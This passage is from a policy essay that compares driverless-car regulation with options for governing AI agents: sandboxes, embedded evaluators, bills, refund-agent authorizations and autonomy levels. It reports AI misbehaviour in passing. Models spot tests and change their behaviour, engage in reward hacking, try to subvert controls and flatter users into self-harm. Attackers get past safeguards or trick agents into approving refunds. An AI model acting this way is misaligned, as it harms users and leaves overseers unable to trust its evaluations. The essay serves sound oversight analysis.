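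Both indexes measure what companies disclose, so a customer can't tell from an empty field whether the company ran a test, or from a full one whether the test was any good. IBM's score of 95 is for openness and doesn't show that its models are safer than those of a company with half the score. The indexes do show how much companies disclose when the choice is left to them, because both teams gathered their data before SB 53 took effect. The next editions should give some idea of what the law has changed.

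### Sandboxes

A sandbox is the closest thing AI has to the exemptions that NHTSA gives car companies. The three main schemes relax different things:

| | EU AI Act | Utah | SANDBOX Act (US Senate bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials relax | Fines under the Act | State rules and penalties that the agreement names | Federal regulations that the applicant names |
| For how long | A limited period set in each plan | 12 months, plus one extension of 12 months | Two years, renewable up to ten in all |
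| Main conditions | Follow the agreed plan and officials' guidance in good faith | Safeguards and reporting set in each agreement | Explain the risks and how to reduce them, and report harm within 72 hours |
| Companies so far | 12 projects in Spain's first round | A handful | None, as it is not law |

Companies in the EU's sandboxes must still meet the Act's requirements. Officials advise the company while it builds its system and write a report at the end, which the company can use as evidence when it assesses itself. The company remains liable for any harm it causes. The Act also lets a provider test a high-risk system with real users outside a sandbox if it registers the test and the authorities approve its plan. These tests can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. The Omnibus strengthened both schemes, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026),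 but gave governments another year to open their sandboxes. Spain started early and chose its 12 projects in 2025.

A 2024 law lets Utah's office of AI policy sign what the state calls regulatory mitigation agreements. One of the first covered ElizaChat, a mental health chatbot for teenagers. The best known, announced in January 2026, lets software from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, a job that state law otherwise reserves for licensed professionals. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software handles that class alone. The agreement excludes riskier products such as controlled substances.

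If the doctors find no serious error in 250 reviews, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, below about one in 80. That may be good enough for a drug with mild side effects, but it would still allow up to about 120 serious errors over 10,000 renewals. The condition is useful mainly because it would catch a bad system early. Later monitoring has to catch less frequent errors, as with the mileage that California requires of robotaxis.

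Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. A company would apply to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would pass the request to the agencies whose rules it affects. Each agency would have 90 days to respond, and the White House would treat silence as no objection. Under NHTSA's exemption process, by contrast, a car company has to wait until the agency answers. The bill would therefore fix the delay that carmakers complained of, but a short-staffed agency that missed the deadline would be treated as having no objection. The bill has no equivalent of the 2,500-vehicle cap on NHTSA's exemptions.

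### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A developer's own staff may use a model for months before the public does. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers with access only to the model cannot see. Models can also recognize a test and behave differently during it. Apollo sells external testing and stands to gain from the argument, but the incident supports it.

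Anthropic and OpenAI both promised independent evaluators deeper access in September 2026. Anthropic acted first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto its conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

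OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with four organizations and narrower terms. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert their training or the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model games its grading (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). The other two are METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

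Safety researchers soon pointed out that this was not what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not cleared in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the assessors credible and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but says the program does not meet Altman's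 pledge.

The restriction on conversations matters most. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging in San Francisco when its regulators did not. An assessor who can speak freely only to approved people might miss the same kind of fact. Apollo did secure one good safeguard, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Readers will at least know what access Apollo was denied, which is more than they learned from most of the voluntary car reports.

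Both programs rest on agreements that the companies negotiated themselves. Companies also face some outside pressure. They pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. The law requires NHTSA's car standards to use repeatable tests, but hardly any tests for agents are repeatable yet.

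### Release reviews and the bills in Congress

OpenAI has also tightened its own procedure. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release, along with safety cases of the kind that California requires of robotaxi companies. The reviewers do sometimes refuse a model. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But OpenAI writes the standard, judges the case and bears the cost of a delay, and it could relax the procedure whenever a competitor got ahead.

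*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would give the government that decision, or a veto over it. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Lead sponsor | Who would test the model | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal standards to meet, but the government could block a dangerous model |
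| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organizations | The developer would need approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Rep. Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside the company | The model would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to the California permit. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, so it may change less than it appears to, though a company could challenge an informal practice more easily than a statute. The SAFE AI Act goes further in other ways. Evaluators would test models before the company's own staff used them, which addresses Apollo's objection to late testing. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow.

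The revised FRONTIER Act is more favorable to the states than the original, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin presented in July with Trahan's support. The original would have set uniform national rules on audits, incident reports and risk frameworks to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte, a Republican, is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy.

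All three will have to start again when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Timing is also the main weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, government evaluators might not begin routine testing until September 2028.

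## Which lessons carry over from cars to AI agents

Lawmakers could copy for AI agents any of the three routes used to allow vehicles on the road: the maker certifies its own product, the regulator grants a conditional exemption, or an authority approves the product before it is used. All three depend on facts about cars that are easy to overlook. NHTSA could compare the Zoox robotaxi with cars that meet the standards, and it knows how many robotaxis there are, where they run and who can take them off the road.

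Comparisons between driverless cars and agents have dealt mostly with levels of autonomy, as Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet (2026) point out in *Relational Archetypes*. According to Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, language models and driving software differ fundamentally because driving errors endanger everyone on the road. That contrast is less sharp now that language models can act as agents that pay bills and delete files, instead of only writing text.

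### What the vehicle routes need

The answer for an agent depends partly on where its model runs. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and customers use it over the internet. With an "open-weight" model, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can run a copy. A developer that hosts its model is in roughly the same position as a robotaxi company that owns its fleet. Cars have no good equivalent of an open-weight model, because Tesla can still update a Cybercab's software after selling it.

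| Condition | Cars | Hosted agent | Agent on a downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compliant product to compare with | Cars that meet the federal standards | None, though a person doing the same job may serve for a narrow task | The same |
| A bounded operating domain | Named streets, speeds and weather | Possible if the provider limits tools and tasks | Only if whoever runs the copy sets limits |
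| Countable units | Every car has an identification number | The provider can count accounts and sessions | Nobody can count the copies |
| Power to stop the fleet | The operator can park its cars | The provider can cut off access | Nobody can stop every copy |
| Visible, traceable harm | Crashes leave damage, witnesses and police reports | The provider has logs but may not recognize harm in them | Logs exist only if the user keeps them |
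| Recall as a backstop | NHTSA can order one | Technically easy, but no US regulator has a recall power written for agents | A recall cannot reach the copies |

The lack of a comparator matters most for exemptions, since NHTSA needed one to excuse the missing pedal in Zoox's vehicle. A regulator could compare an agent with its previous version, but that would show only whether the agent had improved. A person doing the same job is a better benchmark, provided that the job is narrow. Suppose an agent gets 1% of room bookings wrong and 10% of shop repairs. If nine tasks in ten are bookings, its overall error rate is 1.9%, but if half are repairs, the same agent's rate is 5.5%. A single error rate for a general-purpose agent therefore depends mostly on which tasks its customers give it.

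Test results for AI agents also carry over less well to other situations than those for cars. As *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) explains, a car that withstands a crash test at 100 km/h should withstand a slower crash, because engineers understand the physics. Nobody knows which variables determine a model's output, so an agent that handles a complicated refund may still fail at a simple one.

### Drawing a boundary

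The operating domain is the idea AI researchers have borrowed most directly from driverless cars. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed defining one for general AI models, arguing that evaluating their risk is otherwise "intractable" because they have too many applications. Aviation authorities, for example, certify a particular aircraft design rather than a generic vehicle for every use. Khlaaf therefore proposed that developers assess each intended use separately, listing the people involved, the ways into the system, the groups who might suffer discrimination and the assets at stake.

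*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends the same approach for railways and cites a model that looks for faulty welds in photographs. That model has a natural boundary, whereas an agent's boundary changes whenever someone gives it a new tool. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of the EU's AI Act, because an agent's risks often come from new permissions and settings that have little to do with its intended purpose.

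The boundary is imperfect even for cars. Koopman, an engineer who specializes in the safety of automated vehicles, noted in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety* (2025) that the usual definition of a safety case assumes "a given operating environment", whereas real environments change and nobody can define them completely. Robotaxis have had this problem in roadworks and power cuts. An agent has it every time a website changes its checkout page, so its safety case would need revising more often.

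### Counting, stopping and tracing agents

A cap on the number of agents would not work like the cap on exempt vehicles because anyone can replicate software without limit, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. One hosted agent may also serve 10,000 people at once. Officials would have to cap something else, such as customer accounts or money spent.

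*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry that records who created and authorized each agent. A government department could then refuse to deal with unregistered agents, much as police can stop a car without plates. But agents released before the registry opened, including any that copy themselves, would have no record. An unregistered agent could also avoid the places that check for registration.

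A hosted model is easier to withdraw than an open-weight one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Users of such a model can also switch off its filters or train it further to remove its safeguards.

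Harm from AI agents is harder to notice than a car crash, and it can be hard to trace. Fodouop (2023), in *The Road to Optimal Safety*, argued that NHTSA could adapt its rules step by step using the industry's own data and simulations. That approach works because somebody usually notices a crash. Even a firm that discovers that an agent has leaked a customer file may not know whether to blame the model's developer, the company that built the agent or its own settings. *Regulating AI Agents* calls this the "many-hands problem". The problem is worse with downloadable models, because several people in different countries may have modified the copy.

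Developers of downloadable models can get some indirect evidence of how people use the copies. They can watch for abuse of similar hosted models, or build in identifying marks that help trace modified versions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests both, but says they do not close the gap.

A recall is the last resort for cars. *Regulating Driving Automation Safety* (Wansley, 2024) proposed that NHTSA use recalls to make developers restrict where their systems operate until they have safer code. Waymo's recalls over floods and roadworks worked much like this. The method would suit hosted agents well, because a regulator could order the provider to switch off one tool and leave the rest running.

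### People who want the agent to fail

Few people try to make a robotaxi crash, but many would try to trick an AI agent into sending them money. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time within ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, and an attacker who made 50 would get through at least once about 97% of the time. Real attackers would probably do better because they learn from each failure.

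AI models' protections are improving. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The testers still got past the protections of every system they tested.

Safety statistics that work for cars are less reliable for AI agents, because agents face attackers. A clean record over millions of miles is good evidence that a car is safe because road conditions aren't chosen to make it fail. An agent's clean record with honest customers is weak evidence of how it will behave once one customer finds a trick and posts it online, since the trick may work against every copy of the agent. Tests before release are also weaker evidence for agents, because some models can tell a test from real use and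 change their behavior, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

### Levels of autonomy

Car engineers use a six-level scale from SAE International, which runs from no automation (level 0) to a car that drives itself anywhere (level 5). Such scales are older than driverless cars. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and cites the SAE scale as proof that regulation can be based on levels.

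Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted SAE's levels for agents in 2025. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes their version, a level 1 agent does a single automated task, a level 2 agent does a range of tasks, and a level 5 agent does everything without oversight. This scale combines the range of an agent's tasks with its independence, and a regulator would want to separate the two. For example, an agent that issues refunds all night with nobody watching does only one task, but does it with complete independence.

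Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, avoid the problem by asking only what role the user plays. Applied to the manager who needs a meeting room, their five levels look like this:

| Level | User's role | How the room gets booked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The manager searches for venues and asks the agent to summarize a page |
| 2 | Collaborator | The manager phones one venue while the agent emails two others |
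| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the search and asks which venues the manager prefers |
| 4 | Approver | The agent picks a venue and asks only before it pays the deposit |
| 5 | Observer | The agent books and pays, and the manager can read the log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, so even a very capable agent can be made to ask before every payment. They propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", each setting the highest level allowed for an agent with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent and an "autonomy case", modeled on a safety case, and the outside body would test both. Adding a tool would void the certificate.

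To find an agent's level, testers would first let it work alone, then add human help in stages until it succeeded often enough. This is a sensible way to set a limit, but it can misdescribe the agent. An agent that fails alone and never asks for help would get a low rating, even though it behaves like a fully autonomous one.

An agent's level also doesn't measure how well it does the job, just as a level 4 car may run red lights. And a person assigned to oversee a system may provide little oversight in practice. Uber's test car in Tempe had a backup driver who was not watching the road. Feng and colleagues worry about a similar problem with level 4 agents, where a busy user may approve whatever appears on the screen.

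### A conditional authorization for a refund agent

For agents, *AI-GRACE* (2026) describes a document much like NHTSA's operational authorizations, an "Agent Operating Envelope", which lists permitted actions, accounts, tools, limits and the conditions for withdrawing permission. Suppose an online retailer handles 400 refund claims a day, worth $40 each on average, and its staff decide 2% of them wrongly. An authorization for an agent to take over might read as follows, with invented figures throughout:

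| Term | Draft condition |
|---|---|
| Comparator | The agent decides no more than 2% of claims wrongly, as staff do now, and the retailer counts wrong refusals separately |
| Permitted tools | Read the order and the returns policy, refund the original payment method, and pass a claim to a person |
| Spending limit | $100 a refund, $300 a customer in 90 days and $20,000 a day in total |
| Number of accounts | 200,000 customers at first, with more by a later letter |
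| Reports | Monthly totals of claims, refusals, payments and audited errors, and notice of any data leak or successful trick within one business day |
| Changes | A new tool or model needs a new letter, and smaller changes follow a plan agreed in advance |
| Stop order | The retailer cuts off the agent's access to payments within 15 minutes, and staff take over |

Officials could quickly check whether the agent makes fewer errors than the staff. If it made errors as often as they do, an audit of 1,000 random claims would find about 20, and the chance of finding 12 or fewer would be less than 5%. Finding 12 or fewer would therefore be good evidence that the agent was better. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would have about a 79% chance of meeting that threshold. The claims would take two and a half days to arrive, and one person could check them in about two weeks at five minutes each.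 A full quota of Zoox robotaxis would need about two years to gather comparable evidence on deaths.

Wrong refusals deserve the most attention from officials because they save the retailer money, whereas the retailer already has every reason to stop overpaying. Lorente and colleagues observe that the same system can assist one person while competing with another, and here the agent assists the retailer at the customer's expense. In the abstract of a talk at the Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo (2026), Koopman favors treating safety as a set of separate constraints rather than a single risk figure to minimize. On that view, a low error rate would not make up for a leak of customer data.

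The payment system has to enforce the spending limit, because an attacker may persuade the agent to ignore a limit written in its instructions. Then even a phrase that made the agent approve every claim would cost at most $20,000 a day, and a thief would need at least 67 customer accounts to take the full amount.

It matters whether an agent can pass a claim to a person. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested customer service agents that had to work from incomplete memories. The most advanced models passed the case to a human when they had a tool for it. Without the tool, three of the four made the wrong exchange. Weaker models made the wrong exchange even with the tool, so the letter should also name the model.

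Rule changes need their own check. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five agent-memory systems a policy, then withdrew and replaced it. None enforced the withdrawal by default, and the old policy could lead the agent to an unsafe action. So if the retailer cut its refund period from 60 days to 30, its agent might keep using 60. Shen and colleagues built a filter that withholds outdated records, and the authorization could require such a filter. The retailer could also run a sample of each week's claims through both its current agent and a frozen copy of the approved version, a method that *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes for military systems.

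These terms work whether the model is hosted or downloaded, because they bind the retailer, which controls the payments. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues more generally for authorizing each deployment rather than the model. A downloaded model still carries one extra risk, because a developer that discovers a flaw cannot fix the retailer's copy and may not know that the retailer has the model.

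### The same letter for an agent with a whole computer

Now suppose a company sells an agent that controls a customer's entire computer, including the browser, email, files and command line. An official who starts from the refund letter can keep only part of each term:

| Term | What the official can still write | What no longer works |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | An error rate on a sample of chosen tasks | A rate for the whole job, because customers choose the tasks |
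| Permitted tools | A list of programs | A list of actions, because a browser alone can post, buy, sell and sign |
| Spending limit | A limit on the card the customer provides | A limit on losses, which may come from deleted files or a bad contract |
| Number of accounts | A cap on customers, if the provider hosts the model | A cap on copies, or on accounts the agent opens elsewhere |
| Reports | Hours run, programs used and complaints | An error count, because nobody checks most of the work |
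| Changes | Notice of a new model | A new letter for each new setting, because the agent enters one with every new website |
| Stop order | An order to cut off a hosted model | An order that undoes emails already sent, or that reaches a downloaded copy |

A spending limit does not cap all the damage an agent can do. An agent with a $500 card limit could still delete the firm's customer list with one command that costs nothing. Attacks are also easier because the agent reads whatever web pages and emails it receives, so a thief no longer has to be a customer.

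Officials can restore some of the lost terms by narrowing the agent, for example by requiring it to work on a copy of the firm's files or to ask before any action it can't reverse. But a manager who has to approve 200 actions a day will soon stop reading the requests, and customers buy such an agent because it isn't confined to a list of tasks. To get back every term in the refund letter, the provider would in effect have to sell several narrow agents. A customer who runs a downloaded model can remove even these restrictions.

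### Permission in stages

Staged authorization is attractive because it limits harm while evidence accumulates and lets officials tighten the terms without first proving a defect. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes four stages, from agents that only advise to agents that act within audited limits. An agent would move up only after demonstrating reliability. *CAGE-1* (2026) starts agents in a sandbox without access to live systems, and recommends that most companies begin with agents that cannot act without human approval. Zoox's demonstration fleet started similarly, with 50 vehicles on the road at a time.

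The method works well for the refund agent and badly for the agent with access to a whole computer. Reliability at one stage is evidence about the next only if the tasks are similar. The method also takes a lot of staff. NHTSA granted two driverless exemptions in about eight years. If 1,000 retailers applied to use refund agents and an official spent a week on each application, the work would take about 20 people a year, and other uses of agents would add more applications.

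Officials could respond with a single authorization open to any retailer that meets its terms. After a few years the authorization would be much like a standard, and retailers could certify that they meet it. Staged permission may therefore be most useful for learning what the standard should require.

### Self-certification, penalties and lawsuits

People who would rather let companies release agents and hold them responsible for the results can point to the drawbacks of caution. The R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* argues that policy should be based on real-world results, not speculative fears. Lindsey (2026), in the *Washington University Law Review*, draws lessons for AI from the failure of the Red Flag Acts, which required a person to walk ahead of early self-propelled vehicles. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that licensing may push development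 to countries without it, and notes that the United States has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models.

Liability law could then serve much of the regulator's purpose. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has studied automated driving since 2011, concluded that product liability, though imperfect, is probably compatible with the technology. In his list of *Publications*, he summarizes an earlier article in which he argued that sellers who gain more information about their products, and more control over them, may take on wider duties to the people those products endanger. That reasoning would apply much better to the host of an agent, which can see every session, than to the developer of a downloaded model. Wansley's plan for cars would add to liability by requiring universal crash reports and remote data links in all new vehicles.

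A case Smith described to the Senate shows the strength and the limits of lawsuits. In 2019 a driver relying on Tesla's driver assistance went through a stop sign, killed one person and seriously injured another. A jury's verdict against Tesla included $200 million in punitive damages, nearly 100 times the total fines Cruise paid for concealing the dragging in San Francisco. But for years Tesla insisted it did not have key data on the crash, until an independent expert recovered the data from the car. The victims could sue only because they weren't Tesla customers, whose contracts require arbitration.

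Smith objects in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026) that forced arbitration splits a pattern of failures into separate disputes, each too small to pursue. The same would be true of AI agents. A customer is unlikely to sue over a wrongly refused $40 refund, and a retailer that has agreed to arbitrate may never learn that 1,000 other retailers had the same fault.

Self-certification also needs something definite to certify. If a company certifies that its agent cannot refund more than $100, a tester can check. A declaration that an agent is "safe" is too vague to be proved false, so a penalty for false certificates would deter nobody. Even with written standards to certify against, Tesla has kept its reasons for certifying the Cybercab confidential. For cars, Smith suggests judging the company's trustworthiness, because it is the best available proxy for safety when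 direct proof takes millions of miles. That seems sensible for agents too, although regulators would need access inside the company to judge it, and they might not have found Cruise out any sooner.

### Approval before release

Requiring approval settles whether the developer must prove safety or the regulator must prove danger, a question Smith raised in a 2023 talk, *What Automated Driving Can Teach Us About Generative AI*. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) recommends compulsory testing before deployment, tied to standard levels of agency, with limits for particular industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a similar proposal by Wasil, taken from nuclear regulation, that would require developers to show that certain risks stay below a set threshold. The legal scholar Amin Yacoub wanted NHTSA to review automated driving technology before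 use, as regulators do with drugs, according to The Regulatory Review's *Designing a Regulatory Check on Autonomous Vehicles* (2023).

The case for review before release is most persuasive for downloadable models. A regulator that allows a hosted agent out too early can have it withdrawn the same day, but published weights can't be recalled. Casper and colleagues suggest partial access before full release, so that developers can see unexpected uses while they can still change their plans. They also recommend testing versions that have been deliberately tampered with. Testing only the original would reveal little, because users can train the safeguards away.

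The main objection is that reviewers don't yet know what to test. Khlaaf compares a general-purpose agent to a generic vehicle, which nobody certifies, and a pass could reassure people without making them safer. The software will also change after approval, as it does in robotaxis. Smith told the Senate that safety is "a marriage, not a wedding". Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, includes among the lessons for deploying automated decision-makers that maintaining AI matters as much as creating it.

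Approval is more workable if it focuses on a few severe dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, because reviewers can define failure in advance. Even then, it would not cover every model, because developers abroad can publish weights without US approval. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the leading models. The US government could still control how American companies use these models, for example by barring a retailer from connecting one to its payment system.
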